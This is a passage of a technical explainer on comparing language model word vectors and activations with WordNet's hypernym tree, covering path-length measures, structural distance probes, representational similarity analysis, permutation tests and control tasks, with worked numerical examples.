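# Probing language model activations for WordNet hypernym distances

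## WordNet's hypernym tree and the word vectors compared with it

WordNet is an English lexical database that researchers at Princeton University built by hand. It groups words into sets that share a meaning and links the sets by relations, mainly "is a kind of". For example, an owl is a kind of bird, and a bird is a kind of vertebrate. The distance between two entries can be measured by counting the links between them. A language model represents a word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned from text, and the distance between two vectors can also be measured. Researchers have tested whether the distances between word vectors follow those in WordNet, using models from word2vec to Llama 2. They sometimes compare the vectors as they are and sometimes apply a trained linear map first, and their scores range from weak to strong. Much of that variation comes from choices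 about what to measure, starting with what to measure in WordNet.

### Synsets, links and path length

A node in WordNet is a synset (short for "synonym set"), which groups one or more words that share a single sense. The synset for the animal dog, for example, contains *dog*, *domestic dog* and *Canis familiaris*, according to *Sample usage for wordnet* in the manual for NLTK, a Python text-processing library. Its label is dog.n.01, where n stands for noun and 01 distinguishes this sense from others. A synset can link upward to a more general synset, called its hypernym, and downward to more specific ones, called its hyponyms. Only nouns and verbs have these links. The noun hierarchy is much larger, with 82,115 synsets compared with 13,767 for verbs in version 3.0, according to openSUSE's *wnstats* manual page. Every chain of noun hypernyms ends at one root, *entity*.

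Path length is the number of hypernym links on the shortest route between two synsets. Seven nodes are enough to show how it works:

```
organism
├── plant
│   ├── flower
│   └── tree
└── animal
    ├── bird
    └── fish
```

Bird and fish are both directly under animal, so the path between them has 2 links. The path from bird to flower has 4 links, because it goes up through animal to organism and then down through plant to flower.

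The path from bird to flower is longer in the real WordNet hierarchy. It runs through vertebrate, chordate, animal, organism, plant, vascular plant, seed plant and angiosperm, and has 9 links. The levels listed in World Of Taxonomy, an online catalogue of classification systems, give the same count. With *entity* at level 1, organism is at level 6, *bird.n.01* at level 10 and *flower.n.01* at level 11, so bird is 4 links below organism and flower is 5. The five added nodes reflect how finely zoologists and botanists classify animals and plants. Adding *angiosperm* to WordNet would not change how people use *bird* and *flower* in ordinary English, so it would not move the vectors for those words further apart. Experimenters can contract the tree to remove such nodes, as one analysis of word2vec does.

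### Links of unequal length

Counting links is a sensible way to measure semantic distance only if each link covers about the same distance, and WordNet's links do not. *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (Resnik, 2011; first published in 1999) notes that one link joins *rabbit ears* to *television antenna*, a very narrow step, while one link also joins *phytoplankton* to *living thing*, a much wider one. The hierarchy is also denser in some regions than in others. *A Comparison of WordNet and Roget's Taxonomy for Measuring Semantic Similarity* points out that animals and plants take up a disproportionate share of it, so a uniform sample of noun synsets contains many of them.

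Resnik measured how much this matters by comparing path length with human judgment. In an earlier experiment, 38 students had rated 30 pairs of nouns for similarity of meaning, and 28 of the pairs were usable. Path length correlated with the average ratings at 0.66, compared with 0.79 for Resnik's own measure and 0.90 for people who repeated the rating task. Resnik's measure uses word frequencies instead of link counts. It assigns each synset an information content, −log p, where p is the probability that a noun in a text names an instance of that synset, and it scores two synsets by the most informative hypernym they share. *Nickel* and *dime* score high because they share *coin*, which is rare. Two synsets that share only *entity* score zero because every noun names an instance of it.

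Vectors whose distances matched the human ratings perfectly would still correlate with path length at only 0.66 on those 28 pairs. In *Preserving the Hypernym Tree of WordNet in Dense Embeddings*, Zhang and Liu (2020) found a similar Spearman correlation of 0.58 between path similarity and human scores on a larger set, the noun pairs of SimLex-999, a standard collection of rated word pairs. A moderate correlation with WordNet can therefore mean either that a model's geometry is poor or that it is closer to human judgment than WordNet is.

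Long paths are the least informative. The noun synsets form about 3 billion pairs, and Kutuzov, Dorgham and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Graph Embeddings from WordNet-based Similarity Measures*, point out that the overwhelming majority are unrelated. WordNet places *ambulance* nearer to *president* than to *general*, but hardly any task needs that knowledge. A correlation over all pairs gives most of the weight to such comparisons.

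### Several parents and several senses

WordNet's noun hierarchy is a directed acyclic graph rather than a strict tree, because some synsets have more than one hypernym. Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, counted 1,421 such noun synsets: 1,387 have two hypernyms, 30 have three, 3 have four and one has five. These are under 2 percent of noun synsets, but more are affected, because everything below a synset with two parents inherits both routes to the root. *Person* has both *organism* and *causal agent* above it, so every kind of person in WordNet has at least two routes. Cars also have two, in an example from the NLTK textbook, because a wheeled vehicle is classed as both a vehicle and a container.

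A second hypernym can create a shortcut through the tree. Dog has the hypernyms *canine* and *domestic animal*. The path from dog to animal through canine has 7 links, passing through carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate. Princeton University's *noun.animal* (2011), the source file for this part of the database, puts domestic animal directly under animal, so the path through it has only 2. This also affects the distance between dog and bird. Both are vertebrates, and the path that meets at vertebrate has 6 links, but the shortest path goes through domestic animal, meets at animal and has 5. WordNet thus places dogs closer to birds than zoology alone would, because it also classes dogs as domestic animals.

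One remedy is to prune the graph until every synset has one parent. Koeva and Hristov did this by hand and concluded that many of the extra links express a relation other than "is a kind of". They most often relabelled these links as describing a function or a characteristic of the thing. But the pruning involves judgment. Hristov (2025), in *Large Language Models for Lexical Resource Enhancement*, asked four language models to pick the best hypernym for 1,339 of these synsets, and each model's choice matched the manual one in 45 to 54 percent of cases. Nearly all the synsets have two candidates, so random choices would match about as often.

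Ambiguous words complicate the comparison because path length is defined between synsets, while a model's vectors belong to words. *Dog* has seven noun senses in WordNet, including a cad, a frankfurter and an andiron, and 15,935 of the 117,798 nouns have more than one sense. Getting a single distance for two words therefore requires choosing a sense for each. Resnik follows the convention of comparing every pair of senses and keeping the closest, which works for *doctor* and *nurse* but can give misleading results. Under his measure, *tobacco* came out more similar to *horse* than to *alcohol*, because *horse* is also slang for heroin and the two words share the hypernym *narcotic*. Taking the first listed sense, which is usually the most frequent, is simpler, but a model's vector may reflect the other senses too.

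### Leacock-Chodorow and Wu-Palmer similarity

Two older measures adjust the raw link count, and both turn up in experiments on model vectors. Leacock-Chodorow similarity is

sim(a, b) = −log( p / 2D )

where p is the length of the shortest path and D is the depth of the whole taxonomy. For dog and cat, which meet at carnivore after two links each, NLTK gives 2.028. That is the natural logarithm of 38/5: the library counts the five synsets on the path, not the four links between them, and uses a depth of 19 for nouns. Since D is the same for every pair of nouns, the formula only rescales path length and cannot change which pair ranks as closer. A Spearman correlation, which depends on ranks alone, comes out identical for the two measures. Zhang and Liu's results show exactly this, with 0.58 for both on nouns and 0.39 for both on verbs. Only when they pooled nouns and verbs, whose taxonomies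 differ in depth, did the scores separate.

Wu-Palmer similarity does change the ranking, because it takes account of how high in the hierarchy two synsets meet. Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, devised it to help a machine translation system choose Chinese equivalents for English verbs. Let c be the most specific hypernym that a and b share. Then

sim(a, b) = 2·N3 / (N1 + N2 + 2·N3)

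where N1 and N2 are the distances from a and b up to c, and N3 is the distance from c to the root. Wu and Palmer counted nodes along these routes. *Description and Evaluation of Semantic Similarity Measures Approaches* (2013) counts links, which puts the root at depth 0, while NLTK puts it at depth 1. For bird and fish, c is animal. Counting links, all three distances are 1, and the similarity is 2/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. With the root at depth 1, N3 becomes 2 and the result is 4/6, or 0.67. The same arithmetic for other pairs in the small tree gives:

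| Pair | Path length | Wu-Palmer, root at depth 0 | Wu-Palmer, root at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird, animal | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| bird, fish | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| plant, animal | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| bird, plant | 3 | 0 | 0.40 |
| bird, flower | 4 | 0 | 0.33 |

Bird and fish have the same path length as plant and animal, but their Wu-Palmer similarity is higher because their closest shared ancestor is deeper in the tree. This partly corrects for links that cover unequal differences in meaning, assuming that links near the root cover the largest ones. The scores in the table also depend on whether the root has depth 0 or 1. At depth 0, every pair whose closest shared ancestor is the root scores zero, however far apart its members are. The choice matters little deep in the full WordNet hierarchy, where dog and cat score 0.846 with the root at depth 0 and 0.857 with it at depth 1.

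### Static, contextual and unembedding vectors

The simplest word vectors in the comparison are static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector wherever it occurs. The skip-gram version of word2vec learns them from neighbouring words. As Kutuzov and colleagues describe it, training raises the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) when the words occur near each other in text, and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. GloVe, another widely used method, starts from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together and fits vectors whose dot products approximate the logarithms of those counts. Neither method uses a dictionary or a taxonomy. Because both assign one vector to each spelling, the rodent and the computer device share a single vector for *mouse*, a word Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use to illustrate ambiguity in *Word Senses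 and WordNet*.

Models such as BERT and Llama 2 also begin with static vectors. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a fixed vector for each. Each layer of the model then recomputes every token's vector, mixing in information from other tokens in the passage. A token's vector after a given layer is its activation at that layer. Activations are contextual because they depend on the surrounding text. After a few layers, *mouse* has different vectors in a sentence about cheese and a sentence about keyboards. This could bring a word closer to the position of one particular synset, which a static embedding cannot do for an ambiguous word. It also means that *mouse* has a separate vector for every layer and every sentence, rather than a single vector to compare with WordNet.

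Models that predict the next token also have a fixed vector at the output for each token in their vocabulary, called an unembedding vector. To score the possible continuations of a text, the model takes the dot product of its last activation with each of these vectors, and the token with the highest product is the most likely to come next. Unembedding vectors are convenient to compare with WordNet because they do not depend on a sentence. However, the model uses the unembedding vector for *bird* to predict where *bird* comes next, while an activation at *bird* contains what the model has computed about a word it has already read.

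A WordNet node is not tied to a particular sentence, so anyone who wants contextual activations for it has to choose the input text. The word on its own is the simplest input, but it is unlike most of the text a model trained on, and it doesn't show whether *mouse* means the rodent or the device. Averaging activations over many sentences from a corpus is more natural, but it also mixes senses unless the sentences are first sorted by sense. A dictionary definition settles the sense, but it may contain the hypernym ("a small rodent"), in which case the activation can reflect the prompt instead of anything the model learned in training. Llama 2 and Pythia process text from left to right, so an activation at *mouse* cannot draw on the words that follow it, while BERT uses the text on both sides.

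Many WordNet entries also take up more than one token. *Angiosperm* may be split into several, and *domestic animal* is two words. The experimenter can average the activations of the tokens or use the last one, which in a left-to-right model is the only one computed from the whole entry. Each unembedding vector belongs to a single token, so none corresponds to a whole multi-token entry, and a study that relies on these vectors often has to drop the longer words. The remaining vocabulary consists of short, common nouns. It has fewer of the technical terms that fill the middle of WordNet's chains, and a larger share of its words have several senses.

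## How distance probes and similarity analyses are built and checked

Experimenters can compare word vectors with WordNet's hypernym tree in two main ways. One is to train a linear map, called a distance probe, and measure distances between the mapped vectors. The other is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which involves no training and correlates distances between the original vectors with distances in the tree. A probe can score higher because training can discard the parts of a vector unrelated to the tree. But training can also put information into the map that the model never encoded, so probe scores need more checks.

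### The structural probe

Distance probes began with grammar rather than WordNet. Linguists represent the grammar of a sentence as a dependency tree, in which each word attaches to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", *chef* is one link from *was*, while *store* is four links away despite standing right beside it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether such distances can be read from the activations of BERT and of ELMo, a slightly older contextual model. Their structural probe predicts the distance between words i and j as

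d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

where h_i and h_j are the words' activations at one layer and B is a matrix. The probe subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the difference by B and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training changes only B and leaves the language model as it was. It looks for the B that minimises

Σ over sentences s of (1/|s|²) · Σ over i, j of | tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j) |

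where |s| is the number of words in the sentence. Long sentences have many more pairs of words, and dividing by |s|² stops them from dominating the total. Hewitt and Manning trained on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed English sentences, by gradient descent in batches of 20 sentences. They made up to 40 passes through the data and cut the learning rate tenfold whenever the error on a separate set of sentences failed to reach a new low. Nothing in the formula is specific to grammar. Putting path lengths from WordNet in place of the dependency distances turns it into a hypernym probe.

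The number of rows in B, k, sets how many dimensions remain after the mapping, which limits the probe's rank. BERT-large has activations of 1,024 numbers, so a square B has about a million trainable entries, while one with k = 64 has about 65,000. Hewitt and Manning found that accuracy stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128. They also trained a separate probe for every layer, because the best layer is not known in advance, and got their best results for BERT-large from layers 15 and 16 of 24. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, repeated this on 32 models and found that, for most of them, probes did best in the first half of the layers.

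Hewitt and Manning scored their probes on edge accuracy and Spearman correlation. To compute edge accuracy, they connected the words of each sentence using the set of links with the smallest total predicted distance, then calculated the share of the true links that appeared in that set. For the Spearman score, they correlated each word's predicted distances to the other words in the sentence with the true distances. They averaged these correlations over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. Layer 15 of BERT-large reached an edge accuracy of 82.5 percent and a Spearman score of 0.86, and layer 16 reached 81.7 percent and 0.87.

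Edge accuracy and the Spearman score can rank methods differently. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained a matrix of the same size as the structural probe's, but with an objective that rewards the correct tree instead of the correct distances. Their method's edge accuracy was 11.1 points higher than the structural probe's in English, and it was higher in seven of nine languages. The structural probe had the higher Spearman score in all nine. A map only has to separate near from far to recover the links, whereas the Spearman score depends on the order of all the distances.

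Vectors can also get a high Spearman score without capturing fine detail if the tree has few distinct distances. Among the four bottom nodes of the small organism tree, bird and fish are 2 links apart, as are flower and tree, and every other pair is 4 apart. Vectors that recorded only whether a word names a plant or an animal would put the first two pairs at distance 0 and all the others at the same larger distance, so the Spearman correlation between these distances and path length would be 1.

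### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better, and left open why it did. Squaring cannot change which of two distances is larger, so it doesn't affect a trained probe's Spearman score. It does matter during training, which fits the probe's distances to the link counts themselves. Coenen, Reif and colleagues gave a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019).

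Ordinary distance cannot reproduce a tree that branches. In the small tree, animal is linked to organism, bird and fish. These three should each be 1 from animal and 2 from each other. If organism and bird are 2 apart and animal is 1 from both, then animal must be the midpoint of the line between them. By the same reasoning, animal is the midpoint between organism and fish. Bird and fish would then be at the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

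Squared distance avoids the problem. Give each link its own axis, at right angles to all the others, and place each node at the sum of the links above it. Naming each axis after the node at the lower end of its link gives these coordinates:

| Node | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
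| flower | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting flower from bird gives (−1, 1, −1, 0, 1, 0). The squares of these entries add up to 4, which is the path length between the two words. For bird and fish, the shared animal link cancels, leaving (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1) and a squared distance of 2.

The same construction works for any tree. Links above both nodes cancel in the subtraction, and each link on the path between them contributes a step of length 1. These steps are all at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance equals the number of steps.

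BERT's activations fit this ideal only roughly. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's trained probe to BERT-large and measured the squared length of each link, which would be 1 in the ideal case. The averages for different grammatical relations ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5.

### How many dimensions an exact fit needs

In the table above, each node below the root adds an axis that no node above it uses, so the seven nodes span six dimensions. In general, a tree of n nodes spans n − 1. No other arrangement with the same distances uses fewer dimensions, because the distances between points fix their shape. Coenen and colleagues note that any two exact fits of the same tree differ only by a shift, rotation or reflection.

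A probe with k = 64 can therefore exactly fit a tree of at most 65 nodes. That is enough for almost any sentence, but not for WordNet. WordNet has 82,115 noun synsets, and a tree with that many nodes would need 82,114 dimensions. BERT-large activations have 1,024 dimensions, and multiplying by B cannot add any.

Synsets with several hypernyms can make an exact fit impossible in any number of dimensions. Suppose three synsets share the same two hypernyms, which are 2 links apart. The three synsets must form a triangle whose sides have squared length 2, and each hypernym must be at distance 1 from all three corners. The squared distance between two such points is at most 4/3, which is less than the required 2.

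An approximate fit needs far fewer dimensions than an exact one. Coenen and colleagues point out that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so giving each link a random direction almost reproduces the construction. If the coordinates of each direction are independent draws from a normal distribution, the squared distance between nodes m links apart averages m, with a standard deviation of m√(2/k) in k dimensions. The standard deviation is about 18 percent of the path length at k = 64 and 4 percent at k = 1,024, regardless of tree size. The dimension limit therefore rules out a perfect fit to WordNet but not a high correlation.

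A probe may also score low because it is linear. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) replaced the distance formula with a non-linear one, based on a Gaussian function, that has the same number of trainable parameters. Edge accuracy on multilingual BERT rose in all six languages they tested, from 58.0 to 62.8 percent in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 percent in Tamil. But the Spearman score for English fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. Squared distances under the new formula cannot exceed 2, so the probe learns little from words that are far apart. The formula would suit WordNet badly, since most pairs of nouns are many links apart.

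### Representational similarity analysis

RSA compares two tables of distances between the same words, one from the tree and one from the model. Each pair of words has one entry in each table, and the result is the correlation between the two lists of entries. A complete calculation follows for four nodes of the small tree, using invented vectors: animal is at (0, 0), bird at (1, 2), fish at (3, 0) and flower at (5, 3).

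| Pair | Path length | Rank | Distance between invented vectors | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, bird | 1 | 1.5 | 2.24 | 1 |
| animal, fish | 1 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 3 |
| bird, fish | 2 | 3 | 2.83 | 2 |
| animal, flower | 3 | 4 | 5.83 | 6 |
| bird, flower | 4 | 5.5 | 4.12 | 5 |
| fish, flower | 4 | 5.5 | 3.61 | 4 |

Tied path lengths each get the average of their ranks. The Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks, and here it is 0.71.

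RSA compares the vectors without training a map on them, which makes it a stricter test than a probe. It can be too strict, because every dimension counts towards the distance. *Bird* and *fish* may differ in frequency, spelling and the words they appear with, and a model may encode all of that in the same activation as their place in a taxonomy. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Manning's paper, gives this as the reason for using a linear map. The same model can therefore have a low RSA score and a high probe score.

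### Testing a correlation against shuffled labels

The six entries behind the correlation of 0.71 come from only four vectors, and moving one vector changes three entries, so the entries are not independent. A standard one-sided test, which assumes that they are, would give a p-value of about 0.06. Most of the correlation comes from flower, whose vector is far from the others and whose three path lengths are the longest in the table. With 100 words there are 4,950 entries but still only 100 vectors, so a test that treats the entries as independent will greatly overstate the evidence.

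The Mantel test, a permutation test published by Nathan Mantel in 1967, accounts for the dependence between a table's entries by shuffling words instead of individual entries. It repeatedly reassigns the word labels of one table at random and recomputes the correlation. The p-value is the share of relabellings whose correlation is at least as high as the real one. Shuffling whole words preserves the dependence between entries, so the shuffled correlations show how high a correlation can get by chance in such a table.

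Four words have only 24 possible labellings, so all of them can be checked. The six that leave flower in place give a correlation of 0.71 or more, and the others fall below that. Swapping the labels of animal and bird raises the correlation to 0.88. The p-value is therefore 6/24, or 0.25, about four times the standard test's p-value. The lowest possible p-value with four words is 1/24, but here it is 2/24 because swapping bird and fish leaves the path lengths unchanged.

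The average over all 24 labellings is exactly zero, but other kinds of table have a higher baseline. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) used RSA to test whether a model arranges words for states of water in the same pattern as temperatures. They worked mainly with gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. For each concept, they averaged activations over texts that express it and subtracted the average over texts that do not.

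Each entry in their tables is the cosine distance between two moves, where a move is the difference between two concepts' vectors, such as the step from icy water to boiling water. At layer 10, the table for 49 water moves correlated at 0.62 with the table for the matching moves in degrees Celsius. When the concept labels were shuffled, the correlation still averaged 0.31, and it averaged 0.30 with Fahrenheit temperatures. Two moves that share an endpoint resemble each other, and relabelling the concepts doesn't change which moves share endpoints.

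The water result exceeds its baseline, with a p-value of at most 0.0002 for Celsius. In their tests of metaphors and professions, however, the top 5 percent of shuffled scores began between 0.54 and 0.87, depending on the domain, so an unshuffled correlation of 0.5 would not have been significant at that level. Only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions exceeded their own baselines.

In a plain word-by-word comparison with WordNet, the correlation expected by chance averages zero. The Mantel test shows whether the observed correlation is larger than chance would produce, but with thousands of words, even a weak correlation will be. The test does not show whether the correlation comes from the hierarchy or from something that goes along with it, such as a coarse division into plants and animals.

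### How a probe can memorise the tree

A probe can score perfectly on its training words even if the model's vectors don't encode the hypernym tree. Suppose there are at most 1,024 words, each with one fixed vector of 1,024 numbers, and no vector is a weighted sum of the others. Then some square matrix B sends each word to any position the experimenter chooses, including its exact place in the hypernym tree. If the experimenter first shuffled the words among the tree's nodes, another matrix would fit just as well.

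The most direct remedy is to test the probe on words that appear in none of its training pairs. Holding out pairs is not enough, because both words in a test pair may still appear in other pairs used for training. For example, a probe trained on dog with owl and cat with owl can learn a position for both dog and cat before it is tested on dog with cat. Researchers call the resulting inflation of the score lexical leakage.

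*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe memorises instead of preventing it from memorising. Its example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The control task assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. No language model could have learned these tags from text, so the probe can only get them right by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

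On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was as accurate on real tags as the linear probe, but it could have reached most of that accuracy by memorising words. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Restricting its rank to 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags to 64.0 percent and its accuracy on real tags by only 0.2 points.

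Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of a word is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. A hypernym probe might likewise do best at an early layer because early activations identify words most clearly, not because they encode the taxonomy best.

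Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no trained parameters solves them optimally by returning the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. This makes the control a rather trivial task that looks little like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the probed model has random weights, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them because a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

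White and colleagues did not use a control task for their sentence trees, because control tasks fix a label for each word, while a word's place in a dependency tree changes from sentence to sentence. Control tasks suit WordNet better because the path length between two synsets is always the same. An experimenter can shuffle the nouns among the nodes once, keep that arrangement for training and testing, and see how well a probe learns the scrambled taxonomy. The probe's score on words it saw in training measures memorisation, and its score on unseen words should fall to chance, since nothing about a word predicts its random position.

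### Random trees, untrained models and random maps

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, used randomly generated trees as their control. They trained probes on BERT-large for several kinds of distance, including WordNet path length between words in the same sentence, and also proposed a rotated version of the probe. With the ordinary probe, the Spearman score for WordNet distance was 0.816 on test sentences. For random trees it was only 0.242, even on the sentences used in training. They suspect that the probe reaches 0.242 by learning general properties of trees, such as that two neighbours of the same node are always 2 links apart.

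The gap is large, but the probe may still have memorised words. The WordNet distance between *dog* and *cat* is the same in every sentence, so positions that a probe learns from the training sentences are still correct in the test sentences. With random trees drawn separately for each sentence, the distances change from one sentence to the next. That control shows that the probe cannot memorise thousands of unrelated trees, which is harder than memorising each noun's place in one tree. The scrambled taxonomy would be a closer match because it is also a single tree.

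Untrained models make a different baseline, because they show how much of a score requires any learning from text. Hewitt and Manning passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a network layer with random weights, which mixes in information from neighbouring words without having learned how. Probes on the result reached a Spearman score of 0.73, against 0.86 to 0.87 for BERT-large:

| Input to the probe | Edge accuracy (%) | Spearman score |
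|---|---|---|
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| No vectors; each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors through a random layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

A probe can thus achieve much of a score of 0.86 without a trained contextual layer. The trees from the random layer were mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations, and English grammar often links neighbours. Edge accuracy separates the rows more clearly than the Spearman score does.

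For WordNet, this baseline would need random weights throughout the model. ELMo's context-free vectors are trained and may already encode what words mean, so a random layer on top of them could pass on learned information about the taxonomy. A fully random model's vectors contain nothing learned from text, but they still differ from word to word, which is all a probe needs for memorising.

Coenen and colleagues randomised the map instead of the model. They trained a linear map to bring together BERT activations of words used in the same sense, then assigned each word the sense whose average mapped activation was nearest. With the full 768 dimensions, accuracy was 71.3 percent for the trained map and 70.7 percent for a random matrix of the same shape. Training the map added almost nothing, so the result came from the activations themselves. The gap was wider with only 16 dimensions, at 65.3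 percent for the trained map and 61.0 percent for the random one.

### What syntactic probes respond to besides the tree

A probe that passes these checks may still rely on features that correlate with the structure rather than on the structure itself. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for such features in structural probes trained on layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. They tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 generated sentences that vary one feature at a time.

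The probe was much less accurate when linked words were far apart in the sentence. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs separate the subject from its verb without changing the link between them. A separation of three words lowered the probe's accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree, and at a depth of 10 the trained probe did about as well as the raw activations. A noun between subject and verb, like *cat* in "The mouse by the cat moves", often led the probe to attach the verb to the wrong noun, and did so even more often when the verb form was ungrammatical. The predictability of the words made little difference. Overall, the probes still found links far more accurately than the raw activations did.

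Diego-Simón and colleagues trace part of the bias to the training data, where most links join neighbouring words. A probe trained on WordNet could develop a similar bias. A uniform sample of noun synsets would include many animals and plants, so it would train the probe much more on those than on other nouns, and the probe's average score would mostly reflect how well it handles them.

To test whether probe scores are related to model behavior, Agarwal and colleagues compared the scores of their 32 models with accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences in which the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. Structural probe scores explained about 5 percent of the variation in overall accuracy, which was not statistically significant. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, the correlation was significant only for the agreement of words like *himself* with the noun they refer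 to. A good probe score therefore shows that a linear map can extract the tree from the activations, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the tree.

As a control, they trained a second probe to predict the distance between two words' GloVe vectors from the models' contextual activations, using only pairs with the same part of speech. To check that this probe recovered something independent of context, they applied it to 500 words in ten sentences each and found that a word's mapped vector hardly varied between sentences. A linear map can therefore recover something close to a static embedding from contextual activations, and a WordNet hypernym probe may be relying on that component. Comparing the hypernym probe's score with that of a probe trained directly on GloVe vectors would show whether the contextual activations add anything.

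## Distances between words of one sentence in BERT-large

Limisiewicz and Mareček published one of the earliest hypernym probes in 2021. They designed a new form of distance probe to test whether BERT-large keeps grammar, word meaning and word order in separate directions of its activations. On WordNet distances between words of the same sentence, an ordinary probe reached a Spearman score of 0.816, much higher than later probes have reached on the whole noun graph. However, the task was easier because the probe only had to rank the few nouns or verbs in a sentence, and most of those words had probably appeared in its training data.

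### From treebank sentences to WordNet distances

The sentences came from the English Web Treebank, a corpus of parsed web text with 12,543 training, 2,002 development and 2,077 test sentences. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained separate probes on each of BERT-large's 24 layers. Distance probes were trained to predict the WordNet path length between two nouns or two verbs in the same sentence. Depth probes were trained to predict the number of links from a word up to the WordNet root, using the squared length of a single mapped vector, ‖Bh‖². Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained both kinds of probe for the dependency tree, word order and randomly generated trees.

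"The chef who went to the store was out of food" has three nouns, *chef*, *store* and *food*, which form three pairs. There are no target distances between nouns and verbs. The scoring followed Hewitt and Manning's method, which takes each word's distances to the other words, correlates the probe's ranking of them with the true ranking, and averages the correlations. This works well for dependency trees, where every word has a distance to every other. Here *chef* has only two distances, so its correlation is 1 if the probe puts them in the right order and −1 if it doesn't. A sentence with two nouns has only one distance, so the correlation is undefined. The average therefore combines many very short rankings, and it can change depending on how ties and missing values are handled.

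Limisiewicz and Mareček reported a score of 0.905 for the hypernym probe in an earlier version of the paper and 0.816 in a later one, both at the same layer. The syntax scores and the number of dimensions that the hypernym probe used are the same in both versions, so the drop probably comes from a change in scoring rather than a different probe.

Each word's synset was looked up by dictionary form and part of speech. This distinguishes the noun *dog* from the verb, but not the noun's different senses, such as the animal and the frankfurter. Limisiewicz (2024), in *Interpreting and Controlling Linguistic Features in Multilingual Language Models*, writes that words with several meanings were disambiguated, but doesn't describe the method. The treebank annotates grammar but not word senses, so the most likely method is a fixed rule, such as taking the first sense in WordNet. Under that rule,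 a sentence about a computer mouse and a keyboard would train the probe on the distance between a rodent and a keyboard.

Any fixed rule gives two words the same target distance in every sentence. BERT may use the context to represent the mouse as a device, but this does not raise the probe's score and may lower it. The study also has no static-embedding baseline, so it cannot show whether contextual activations follow WordNet better than fixed word vectors do.

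### Splitting the probe into a rotation and a scaling vector

The new probe starts from a standard result in linear algebra, the singular value decomposition. Any square matrix B is a product of three simpler ones:

B = U D Vᵀ

Vᵀ rotates the space (possibly with a reflection), D stretches or shrinks each of the new axes by its own factor, and U rotates the result again. Writing x for the difference h_i − h_j between two activations, the probe's distance becomes

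‖Bx‖² = ‖U D Vᵀx‖² = ‖D Vᵀx‖² = Σ over k of d_k² (v_k · x)²

U drops out because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. This leaves a set of orthogonal directions v_k, each with a weight d_k. The weights form the scaling vector. The predicted distance is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the two words along each direction.

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the activations for *bird* and *fish* differ by (3, 1), and the rotation picks the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The words differ by 2.83 and 1.41 along these directions, and the squares of these differences are 8 and 2. With weights of 0.5 and 0, which are also squared, the predicted distance is 0.25 × 8 + 0 × 2 = 2, the path length between bird and fish in the small organism tree. The probe uses only one dimension because the second direction has zero weight, but both original coordinates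 still affect the result.

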